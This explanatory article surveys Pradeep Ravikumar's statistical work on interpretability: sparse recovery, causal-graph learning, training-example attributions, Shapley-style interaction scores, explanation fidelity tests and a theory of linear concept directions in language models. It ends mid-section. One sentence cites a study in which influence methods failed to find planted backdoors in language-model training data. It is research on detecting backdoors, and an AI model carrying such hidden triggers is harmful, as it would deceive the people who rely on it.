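# Pradeep Ravikumar on the theory of interpretability and linear representations

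## Ravikumar's career and his statistical approach to interpretability

Pradeep Ravikumar is a professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on statistical machine learning, the mathematical study of what a computer can learn from data and how much data it needs. Since 2018, much of his joint work has concerned interpretability, the attempt to explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does in terms a person can check. A neural network is a function with a very large number of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs are accurate, but they need not have any meaning a person could recognize. Many methods still produce explanations of a network's outputs. Ravikumar and his co-authors treat such an explanation as a statistician treats an estimate. They define the quantity it should recover, then ask under what conditions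 the data or the model determine that quantity.

### Career and collaborators

According to his biographical page at the University of Texas, Ravikumar received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2007 with a thesis on Markov random fields, supervised by John Lafferty, and was a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley with Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu until 2009. He then joined the faculty in Austin, where the computer science department announced his National Science Foundation CAREER award in 2012 and his Sloan fellowship in 2014. He later returned to Carnegie Mellon. The editorial board page of the Journal of Machine Learning Research gives that affiliation and lists him as one of two editors-in-chief, with Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois. According to his homepage, he also leads a group on "Statistical & Symbolic Learning", which tries to combine learning from data with symbolic reasoning.

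Students and postdocs led most of the interpretability papers, and the co-authors can be grouped roughly by subject. Chih-Kuan Yeh worked on explaining single predictions, including the representer points that trace a prediction back to training examples, and on scoring sets of concepts. Che-Ping Tsai continued the work on example-based explanations. Goutham Rajendran and Bryon Aragam worked on when hidden concepts can be recovered, and both co-wrote the 2024 theory of why language models represent concepts as directions. Aragam also co-wrote the papers on causal graphs. Elan Rosenfeld and Runtian Zhai studied models applied to data unlike their training data. Chandler Squires works on causal models with latent variables.

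Ravikumar appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or AI governance. His most relevant work on values is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), led by Ritesh Noothigattu. The team used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They fitted a model of each person's preferences and used the models' predicted votes to decide new dilemmas. The system aggregates people's preferences but does not assess whether those preferences are right.

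### Representations, concepts and identifiability

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer encodes the input as a vector, a list of numbers called the input's representation at that layer. A concept is a property of an input or a word that is meaningful to people, such as gender or language. The numbers in a representation are not labeled with concepts, so anyone looking for gender in the vector has to argue that some pattern in the numbers corresponds to it.

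Language models need two more terms. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, the context. It computes one vector for the context, the embedding λ(x), and stores one vector for each possible next token, the unembedding γ(y). The inner product of the two sets the token's probability:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. A larger inner product means a likelier token.

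A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistician assumes generated the observed data. For example, if the data is a text, a latent variable might be the topic its author had in mind. A latent variable is identifiable if the distribution of the data allows only one value for it, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling.

Suppose we observe only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, or −90 and 100. The numbers are not identifiable, because the sum alone cannot determine them, however many times we observe it. A different kind of observation would help: if we also knew that their product was 21, the numbers would have to be 3 and 7, though we still couldn't tell which came first. We could also make an assumption, such as that one of the numbers is zero, in which case the pair must be 0 and 10. Ravikumar's early work in statistics repeatedly makes a similar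 assumption, called sparsity, that most of the unknown quantities are zero.

### Sparse models and proofs of recovery

The early paper closest to interpretability is about a model that needs no separate explanation. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, predict an outcome Y from variables X₁ to Xₚ with a sum of one-variable curves,

Y = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₚ(Xₚ) + noise,

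and require most of the curves to be zero everywhere. The fitting procedure takes the variables in turn. For each one it computes what the other curves leave unexplained, smooths that remainder into a curve, and shrinks the curve towards zero; a curve too weak to survive the shrinking drops out. A reader can plot the few that remain. Each plot shows everything the model does with its variable, so the explanation is exact.

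The team tested the method on house values in the suburbs of Boston, using 506 observations and ten real variables, to which they added twenty irrelevant ones. The method fitted curves to six of the real variables and discarded all twenty irrelevant ones. The number of rooms and the crime rate were among the strongest variables it kept. The four real variables it dropped, including age and tax, had been kept in other studies. In a second test, the team trained a spam filter on only 300 emails described by 57 attributes. The best version kept 33 attributes, including 80% of those that an earlier analysis of about 3,000 emails had found significant. Its error rate was about 11%, but the team had tuned the method on the test emails, which biases that figure downward.

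The method comes with two theorems. The first shows that, under conditions Ravikumar and colleagues themselves call very strong, the procedure finds exactly the right set of variables as the sample grows, even when the variables vastly outnumber the observations. One condition is that the irrelevant variables must not resemble the relevant ones too closely. The second theorem drops these conditions, and even the assumption that the true relationship is additive, but it guarantees only that predictions will approach those of the best model of this form. A model can therefore predict well while selecting the wrong variables. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (2012) points out that the method may work poorly on data that are not additive, for instance where one variable matters only in the presence of another.

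The same paper describes sparse coding, which rebuilds each small patch of a photograph from a few entries of a learned dictionary of 200 patterns. These patterns look like edges at various angles. Sparse autoencoders, a later tool now common in interpretability, do something similar with a language model's representations.

Why should sparsity rescue an estimate when there are more unknowns than observations? Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues (2010), in *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers*, give a general answer. An M-estimator picks the parameters θ that minimize a loss, which measures the misfit to the data. Theirs adds a penalty λR(θ) that favours simple parameters, for instance the sum of their absolute values. With more parameters than observations the least-squares loss is completely flat in some directions, so that very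 different parameters fit equally well: the sum-of-10 problem again. The theorem asks for two properties:

- *Decomposability.* The penalty of a simple parameter vector plus a deviation from simplicity must equal the sum of their separate penalties. Deviations then get no discount.
- *Restricted strong convexity.* The loss must curve upwards, by at least an amount κ, in the directions where the error can lie. It may be flat elsewhere.

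If λ is large enough, the first property confines the error to a narrow set of directions, and the second ensures that an error in those directions makes the fit worse. If the true vector has s non-zero entries, the squared error is at most 9λ²s/κ² in the simplest case. With the usual choice of λ, this bound is of order s·log(p)/n for p parameters and n observations, so it grows only with the logarithm of the total number of parameters.

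A similar sample-size result holds for graphs. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, study a Markov random field, a network of variables in which a missing edge means that two variables are independent once the others are known. In one of their examples, the variables are politicians' votes, and the task is to find which votes depend directly on each other. They predict each variable from all the others with a sparse regression and draw an edge wherever a coefficient is nonzero. If each of the p variables has at most d neighbours, a sample of order d³·log(p) is enough to recover the whole graph with high probability. Going from 100 politicians to 10,000 therefore only doubles this bound if d stays the same. Here too the proof needs conditions on how strongly the variables depend on one another, and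 nobody can check these without knowing the graph.

### NOTEARS and the search for causal graphs

An edge in such a network has no direction. A causal graph has arrows from causes to effects, and it must contain no cycles, since nothing can be its own cause. The number of acyclic graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and earlier methods searched through them piece by piece. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, with Ravikumar among the co-authors, replaced the search with smooth optimization. They store the strength of each possible arrow among d variables in a matrix W and prove that the graph is acyclic exactly when

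tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

W∘W squares every entry of W, and tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal. The condition works because the diagonal of the k-th power of W∘W adds up all walks of k arrows that return to their starting point, each weighted by the product of the squared strengths along it. The matrix exponential sums these powers over every k, dividing each by k! to keep the numbers manageable. Its first term, the identity matrix, contributes d to the trace, so the remainder after subtracting d comes from cycles. Squaring stops positive and negative strengths from cancelling. With two variables and arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, the left-hand side is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing.

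The function is smooth, so a standard solver can use its slope to adjust every arrow at once. The program takes about 50 lines of Python. In simulations with 10 to 100 variables, NOTEARS clearly beat a leading search method on denser graphs. On real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in immune cells, both methods produced graphs that needed 22 edge corrections to match a consensus graph of 20 edges, while an empty graph would have needed only 20. NOTEARS guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, although on small graphs its solutions came close to the true optimum.

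Three years after NOTEARS was published, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) identified a flaw in its successes on simulated data. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, they showed that in data simulated the usual way, each effect inherits the variation of its causes, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. NOTEARS scores graphs by least squares. With two variables, that score favours the arrow from the smaller variance to the larger, so changing units from metres to millimetres could reverse it. In their simulated graphs, the order of variances agreed with the causal order along more than 94% of directed paths on average. A simple baseline that sorts variables by variance and then runs regressions matched the published performance. When they rescaled every variable to equal variance, NOTEARS no longer found the true graph, or even a graph implying the same independences.

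In *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024), Deng, Bello and colleagues, including Ravikumar, concede that least squares had become a default despite its known statistical limits. They distinguish between identifiable parameters, where only one setting produces the observed distribution, and identifiable structure, where every setting that produces it has the same graph. In the general linear model with Gaussian noise, neither is identifiable, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit the same data perfectly. They instead score graphs by likelihood, with a penalty on the number of arrows. They prove that the best-scoring graphs are the sparsest ones compatible with the data and that rescaling the variables does not change them. If the data do not determine an arrow's direction, the method leaves it open. However, the proof covers only the best-scoring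 graphs, and a solver may not find them. Reisach and colleagues had already observed another likelihood-based method, with a different penalty, fail on rescaled data.

### Robustness and what training leaves in a representation

Another group of papers asks what survives when the data are corrupted, or when the data in use differ from the training data.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, examined the claim that a classifier must give up accuracy to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. They traced the apparent conflict to a definition that counts a change as an attack even when it alters the correct answer, and showed that the conflict disappears once the definition excludes such changes. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, made ordinary training resistant to outliers. They replaced the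 average gradient at each step with a robust estimate, because a few bad examples can shift the average by any amount. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for settings where an attacker flips training labels. Each prediction can come with a certificate that it would have been the same had the attacker flipped up to a stated number of labels.

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well on the part of its data where it performs worst, instead of on average. Outliers tend to fill that part, which makes training unstable. *DORO* (2021), by Zhai, Dan and colleagues, sets aside the examples with the highest losses before looking for the worst case. ML Anthology's page *Ravikumar, Pradeep* lists it as a 2021 paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

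Two papers by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski deal directly with representations. Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every training environment, such as every hospital that supplied scans. It is intended to discard features peculiar to one hospital. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that even in a simple linear setting the method can fail unless the environments outnumber the misleading features. In the non-linear case, the method can fail badly whenever the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation it was meant for.

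Their follow-up, *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), suggests that ordinary training, which minimizes average error, may already learn sufficient features, and that the weak point is how the last layer weights them. They trained image networks this way, then kept the representation fixed and refitted only the last linear layer with data from the new environment. Accuracy rose well above that of methods designed to handle new environments.

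If that holds beyond image benchmarks, it affects anyone who looks for concepts in a network's representation. A network can encode a property in a form that a linear layer can use, while its own last layer gives that property the wrong weight. Finding a concept in the representation therefore shows that the information is available, but only a separate test can show that the prediction depends on it.

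## Explaining a single prediction and checking the explanation

An explanation of a single prediction can identify the training examples behind it or the parts of the input that the model used. Either kind can be wrong, but it can be tested by deleting those examples and retraining, or by changing those parts of the input, to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Ravikumar and his co-authors have worked on both kinds of explanation and on these tests.

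### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the last layer of most networks is linear. Let fᵢ be the representation of training example i just before that layer, and Θ the layer's weights. For a new input t the network computes the score Φₜ = Θ·fₜ and converts it into a probability. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss L over n examples plus a penalty λ‖Θ‖², which keeps the weights small. At a minimum, the slope of this total with respect to Θ is zero:

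(1/n) Σ (∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ) fᵢ + 2λΘ = 0.

Solving for Θ gives a weighted sum of the training representations, and multiplying by fₜ gives the score:

Φₜ = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ·fₜ), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ.

Each term of the sum is a representer value, which measures how much one training example raised or lowered this score. It is the product of a weight αᵢ, which is the same for every new input, and the similarity between the example and the input. The penalty is essential because the formula divides by λ, which would be zero without it.

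In a small example, two training examples have representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels +1 and −1, the loss is ½(Φ − label)², and λ = ¼. The zero-slope condition gives Θ = (½, −½). The model therefore outputs ½ for the first example, which is ½ below its label, and α₁ = ½. By the same reasoning, α₂ = −½. A new input with representation (3, 1) has similarity 3 to the first training example and 1 to the second. The two training examples therefore have representer values of +1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score Θ·fₜ = 1.

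Many networks were trained without such a penalty, so the team refits their last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. The refit took about seven seconds, and computing the representer values then took a tenth of a second per test image. Influence functions, the main alternative, estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. They took more than four minutes per image.

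The team then used the weights to find bad labels. They took the car and horse images in CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the training labels, and trained a logistic regression, whose test accuracy was only 0.55. A simulated inspector checked the examples in order of the size of αᵢ, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. This order uncovered as many flipped labels as influence functions did and gave higher test accuracy, and both methods beat a random order. In logistic regression, however, αᵢ is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so the inspector was checking the worst-fitted examples first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the similarity half of the formula.

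A test on animal photographs used both halves. The network misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. These images showed antelopes alongside other animals but were labeled as the other animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

Because the weight αᵢ does not depend on the new input, an example with a large weight will rank high for every input that resembles it, and inputs of one class resemble each other in the last layer. A user who asks about twelve photographs may get nearly the same answer for all of them. The formula also holds only where the slope is exactly zero, so ordinary training has to be followed by a more precise solver. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the method uses only the final layer, whereas influence functions can use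 the entire model.

### The choice of layer and similarity

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, addressed the last objection for text classifiers, working with a gradient-based method called TracIn. The gradient of an example's loss determines the direction in which training on that example moves the weights. If two examples move the weights in the same direction, training on one also helps the other, so TracIn multiplies their gradients and adds up the products over several checkpoints saved during training. With large models, users often include only the last layer's weights to reduce computation.

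The team argues that the last layer is the wrong one to use, because the updates from different training examples largely cancel there. The clearest case is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. Every training example raises or lowers it, and these changes nearly cancel, yet each example still gets a large influence score from it. The team measures cancellation by dividing the total size of the updates to a set of weights by the net change in those weights. In a small news classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last.

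Their remedy is to apply TracIn to the first layer, which stores one vector per word. Only words that occur in both texts then contribute to the score. The score still reflects more than word overlap, because the gradients have passed back through all the higher layers and so depend on context. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the gradients for "not" were similar when two sentences both used it as a negation, but nearly unrelated when one used it in "not only".

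The evidence comes from deletion tests. The team removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training comments, chosen as the strongest support for one prediction, retrained the model ten times and measured the change in the correct class's score. They did the same with the comments that most opposed the prediction. On toxic comments, with a small version of the language model BERT, the average changes were:

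| Method | Supporting examples removed | Opposing examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | −0.008 | +0.021 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | +0.023 |
| TracIn, first layer | −0.100 | +0.149 |

The gap was similar on news articles and smaller with RoBERTa, a later model. When the team restricted the candidates to comments that shared few words with the test comment, the first layer still did better, helped by the markers that open and close every text. But the effects were small, and they appeared only when the word vectors stayed fixed during training. The team also limits its claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to output a single classification score, so the claim doesn't cover models that generate text.

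Three years later, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) published a rebuttal, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, which argues that cancellation is an unreliable guide to the best layer and that the attention layers in the middle of the network work better. They added noise to eight standard language datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. They also found that averaging scores across layers can hide useful information, and that combining rankings or votes from each layer often works better. Their test measures whether cleaning the data improves overall accuracy, while Yeh and colleagues measured whether deleting a few examples changes one chosen prediction, so the best layer may differ between the two tests.

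Influence functions have a mixed record on large language models. Vitel and Chhabra cite several successful uses, but also a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which three common versions did poorly at finding harmful training data and planted backdoors. Vitel and Chhabra think a better choice of layers could partly fix this. The largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

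Could theory settle which method is right? Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, write down what an attribution to training examples should satisfy, and derive the form it must take. Write φ(i→j) for the effect of example i on the prediction for j. The main axioms are:

- *Self-explanation.* An example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
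- *Symmetric zero.* If i has no effect on j, then j has none on i, provided that each affects its own prediction.
- *Symmetric cycle.* Multiplying the effects around a loop gives the same result in both directions, so that φ(1→2)φ(2→3)φ(3→1) = φ(1→3)φ(3→2)φ(2→1).

Two technical axioms require that the effects vary continuously with the test input and that the similarities behave like inner products. The methods that satisfy all five axioms are exactly those of the form φ(i→x) = αᵢK(i, x), a global importance times a similarity. This form follows mainly from the cycle axiom. Effects can be asymmetric, with i affecting j more than j affects i, but the axiom requires a single number per example, αᵢ, to account for all the asymmetry. Dividing each example's effects by its number leaves a symmetric similarity.

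Representer points and influence functions both score a training example by multiplying a weight by the example's similarity to the new input, and TracIn sums such products over the stages of training. The axioms do not determine which similarity to use, so the dispute over layers is still empirical. They also do not prevent the same training examples from being returned for many inputs, because in every method of this form the weight does not depend on the new input.

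The framework helps separate the causes of failure. Tsai and colleagues ran deletion tests on small networks, removing up to 10% of the training data. On toxic comments, the original representer points scored 0.37, compared with 0.15 for random deletion (higher is better). Still using only the last layer but adding up each example's weight over all of training raised the score to 1.34, and adding the gradients of all layers raised it to 2.08. In this test, more of the improvement came from the weights than from the extra layers. Adding up the weights during training also removes the need to reach an exact minimum, where the losses have flattened out and carry little information.

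### Crediting the features of the input

The other kind of explanation divides the credit for an output among the input's features, such as words or pixels. A popular way to do this is with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. This is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares of a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

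One model outputs 1 only when two features are both present (a logical AND), and another outputs 1 when at least one of them is present (a logical OR). If the features are added one at a time, the second gets all the credit in the AND model, and the first gets it in the OR model. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½ in both models, even though their outputs differ when only one feature is present.

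To tell such models apart, an explanation has to give scores to combinations. The difficulty is that the four conditions, extended to pairs and larger groups, no longer single out one answer. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, restore uniqueness with a further property of Shapley values, namely that they are the best additive approximation to v in a certain weighted least-squares sense. Faith-Shap gives a score E(T) to every group T of at most ℓ features and requires that

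v(S) ≈ Σ E(T), summed over all such groups T inside S,

for every set S. The approximation must be exact when no features are present and when all are. For the other sets, a squared error counts in proportion to (d−1) / [C(d,s)·s·(d−s)], where d is the number of features, s the size of the set and C(d,s) the number of sets of that size. The team proves that only this choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

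With two features and ℓ = 2, the fit is exact. For AND, each feature scores 0 because the output is 0 when only that feature is present, so the pair scores 1. For OR, each feature scores 1 and the pair scores −1, because adding the second feature doesn't change the output when the first is already present.

An earlier proposal, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives the same answer as Faith-Shap for AND, but the two differ on larger problems. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because its individual scores depend only on what each person achieves alone. Each pair must then get +0.1 for the scores to add up to the total payoff, which makes friction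 look like cooperation.

Computing exact values requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, though sampling reduces the number of evaluations. On film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap took about 890 model evaluations to reach a set accuracy, while Shapley-Taylor took 2,800. In one review, "never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive verdict, but the pair counted strongly in favour of one.

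All of this takes v as given, but someone has to decide what the model should see when a feature is "absent". Pukdee, Sam and colleagues also report in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) that Bilodeau and colleagues have shown that common attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave on changed inputs, without further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. Satisfying axioms is therefore not enough to make an attribution a reliable guide to a particular model.

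### Testing an explanation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose two measurements. Let Φ(x) be the list of weights that an explanation gives to the features of input x, and let f be the model. Subtract a random perturbation I from the input. The explanation predicts that the output will fall by I·Φ(x), and infidelity is the expected squared error of that prediction:

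INFD = E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

SENS = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an explanation good, since an explanation that never changes has a sensitivity of zero. Infidelity depends on the perturbations used. If they are tiny changes to single features, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the model's gradient. If they switch off sets of features drawn with the Shapley weights, the best explanation multiplied by the input is the Shapley value. Two attribution methods may therefore disagree only because they describe the model's response to different perturbations.

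The team shows that smoothing, which averages the explanations of many slightly altered copies of the input, can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity, so a steadier explanation need not be less faithful. When the input changes, the averaged explanation changes no more than the individual explanations do on average, so sensitivity falls when only some of them are unstable. Infidelity falls because errors cancel. Suppose that removing a pen stroke lowers the output by 1, and that the explanations at two neighbouring inputs predict 0.4 and 1.6. Each has a squared error of 0.36, but their average is exactly right. This works only if the model changes much less than the explanation between neighbours, and if the errors do not all have the same sign.

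On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains on other datasets were uneven. On CIFAR-10 the gradient's sensitivity did not change, and on ImageNet its infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. An explanation designed to minimize infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04 there, but it was more sensitive than the plain gradient.

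The team tested whether explanations with lower infidelity help people. It trained one model to recognize birds and frogs from a picture and another to recognize them from a caption beside the picture. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half of the image the model had used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three others, about what guessing would give. The study was small, and it favoured the first explanation because its infidelity was defined by removing the left or right half of the image, the same halves participants had to choose between.

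Many other tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output drops. With images, this usually means painting pixels black. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) object that painting a black dog black leaves it unchanged, so the test favours explanations that point to bright pixels. They found that methods with a built-in baseline of zero scored much better when the test replaced features with values near zero than when it used other values.

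Their alternative needs no baseline. For a set of features S, they look for the smallest change to those features alone that alters the predicted class:

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ = 0 outside S.

If an explanation has found the right features, a small change to them should be enough to alter the prediction, and altering it by changing only the other features should take a large change. Finding the smallest such change exactly is intractable, so the team uses a standard adversarial attack, which gives an upper bound. They also search for sets of features that do well on these criteria. The resulting explanations can include blank areas. For a handwritten 7, the search marked the empty space at the upper left, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9.

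As expected, these explanations scored best on the criteria they were designed for. They also did best on most of the older removal tests, although a Shapley-based method beat them on one test with ImageNet. The team suspects that it did so by exploiting pixels to which the network is unusually vulnerable. The same suspicion applies to their own method, which is designed to look for weak spots. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises a related objection to tests that perturb inputs, which is that the altered inputs may not resemble anything the model was trained on. Its own tests alter the model or the data instead.

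### Using explanations to train a model

Pukdee and colleagues start with the explanation and constrain the model to fit it, whereas the methods above explain an existing model. Someone who knows part of the right explanation, for instance that the word "delicious" should count in favour of a restaurant, can require the model to agree with it. Formally, the explanation g(h, x) of model h at input x should lie in a permitted set C(x), with an average violation of at most a tolerance τ.

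The benefit is statistical: fewer models remain admissible, so it takes fewer labelled examples to choose among them. With n labelled examples, the chosen model's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

error of the best admissible model + 2Rₙ + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n).

Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the admissible models can fit random labels. For linear models with many features, requiring the gradient to lie within a small angle τ of a known direction multiplies the usual bound on Rₙ by roughly τ. A tolerance of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, therefore cuts the bound to about a tenth. The full theorem adjusts τ slightly because the constraint is checked on a limited number of examples.

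The first term reflects the risk that a wrong explanation produces a constraint that may exclude every good model, which no amount of labelled data can correct. A constraint can also be too loose to help. For networks with one hidden layer of m units and total output weight at most B, the new bound improves on the standard one only when τ is below 2B/3m, so larger networks need more precise explanations.

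Enforcing the constraint directly is slow because it requires computing gradients of gradients. The team instead alternates between training two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher is trained partly to satisfy the constraint and partly to stay close to the current student. The student then learns from the labelled data and from the teacher's answers on unlabelled data. The team tested this on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, using noisy keyword rules as explanations. The method was still more accurate than ordinary training and the other baselines for most amounts of labelled data. In simulations with exact explanations, its advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a method that used unlabelled data but no explanations predicted just as well, though its gradients matched the true ones less closely.

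## Why language models may represent concepts as directions

Two common interpretability tools are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's representations. A linear probe reads a concept, such as the language of a text, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Steering adds a fixed vector to the representation to change the concept, for instance from English to French. Both tools often work, but their success does not explain why training would arrange concepts this way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which Ravikumar co-authored, derives the arrangement from next-token prediction.

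### Kings, queens and open concepts

Their model assumes that a text reflects a number of binary concepts, which may depend on one another. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so a token reveals the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and the next token settles it, since "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. The context affects each token's probability only through the concepts it fixes.

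A steering vector for gender is a difference such as γ(queen) − γ(king). When we divide the probabilities of the two tokens, the sum in the formula for P(y | x) cancels, which leaves

ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The inner product of an embedding and a steering vector is therefore the log-odds of the concept in that context. Gender is linearly represented if all the steering vectors for gender, including this one and γ(woman) − γ(man), point in the same direction.

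### Matching log-odds

Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts and is "on" (female) with probability 3/4. In every context that leaves gender open, the female word should be three times as likely as the male one. Each steering vector for gender then has inner product ln 3, about 1.10, with the embedding of every such context. The difference between any two of these steering vectors has inner product zero with all these embeddings. The two vectors therefore have the same projection onto the span of these embeddings (the set of all their weighted sums).

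Similar arguments had already explained the parallel differences in older word vectors. This one has several gaps:

- It doesn't cover directions outside the span. Contexts that fix gender may point that way, and there one word has probability zero and the log-odds are infinite.
- If the concept is on exactly half the time, ln 1 = 0. All the projections are then zero and give no direction.
- The theorem requires the 3-to-1 ratio even for words that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" should have probability zero, so the data say nothing about their ratio.

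Independence is also a strong assumption. If a concept depends directly on k others, a more general version of the theorem confines its projected steering vectors to a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. This subspace is a single line when k is zero, but it can have eight dimensions when k is three.

### Gradient descent and the hidden classifier

Contexts that fix a concept provide another reason for linearity, which does not require independence. Let λ₁ be the embedding of a context that indicates only that the gender is female, and λ₀ the embedding of a context that indicates only that it is male. Let Δ be the steering vector of any pair of words that differ only in gender. The wrong word should have almost no probability in either context, so training has to make both exp(−λ₁·Δ) and exp(λ₀·Δ) nearly zero. Δ must therefore have a large positive inner product with λ₁ and a large negative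 one with λ₀, which in effect makes it a linear classifier that separates the two contexts.

Many directions would separate the two classes, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves towards the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between them. Suppose λ₁ = (1, 0), λ₀ = (0, −1) and Δ = (a, b). The loss is e^(−a) + e^(−b), which is small when a and b are both large and positive. Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to e^(−a) and b at a rate proportional to e^(−b), so the smaller number grows faster. Whether Δ starts at (3, 0) or (0, 3), its direction approaches that of (1, 1). All pairs of words that differ only in gender have the same two contexts, so their steering vectors approach the same direction.

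This proof holds the embeddings fixed. A further theorem covers the case where embeddings and unembeddings train together, starting from vectors that are perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet this condition. The steering vectors then also align with λ₁ − λ₀, so the direction that separates the words also separates the contexts.

Both proofs analyze a few terms of the training loss in isolation, but a real model learns all its concepts at once. Jiang and colleagues show that with too few kinds of context, the direction of one concept can depend on the value of another. Their proofs also give each context its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a transformer computes all these vectors with shared parameters.

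### Perpendicular concepts

In language models, steering vectors for unrelated concepts are often nearly perpendicular. This is surprising because next-token prediction does not determine angles. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by ten and dividing that of every unembedding by ten leaves all inner products, and therefore all predictions, unchanged. But two perpendicular unembeddings, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in almost opposite directions. Parallel vectors remain parallel under any such change, so the predictions alone could explain linearity but not perpendicularity.

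The theory gives conditions under which the steering vectors of two concepts are perpendicular. Suppose that gender and language are separate in the network of dependencies, that every combination of concepts can occur, and that the model has learned the right probabilities for the tokens each context allows. Adding context that specifies the language then leaves the odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged. The embeddings before and after this addition therefore have the same inner product with the steering vector for gender, so the change between them is perpendicular to that vector. If each concept also has the same direction among embeddings as among unembeddings, the steering vectors for gender and language are perpendicular.

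In simulations, however, directions were nearly perpendicular even for concepts that depended on each other, so a right angle between two directions in a real model is poor evidence that the concepts are unrelated.

### Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues simulated between 3 and 7 concepts with random dependencies, then trained a model to predict the full combination when some of the concepts were hidden. The model consisted of two lookup tables, one with a vector for each context and the other with a vector for each token. Steering vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of about 0.97 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Because the concepts were dependent, the simple argument from independence cannot explain this result.

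Real text offers far fewer combinations, since many sets of concepts have no word. Alignment weakened when the simulations allowed for this, especially among the embeddings:

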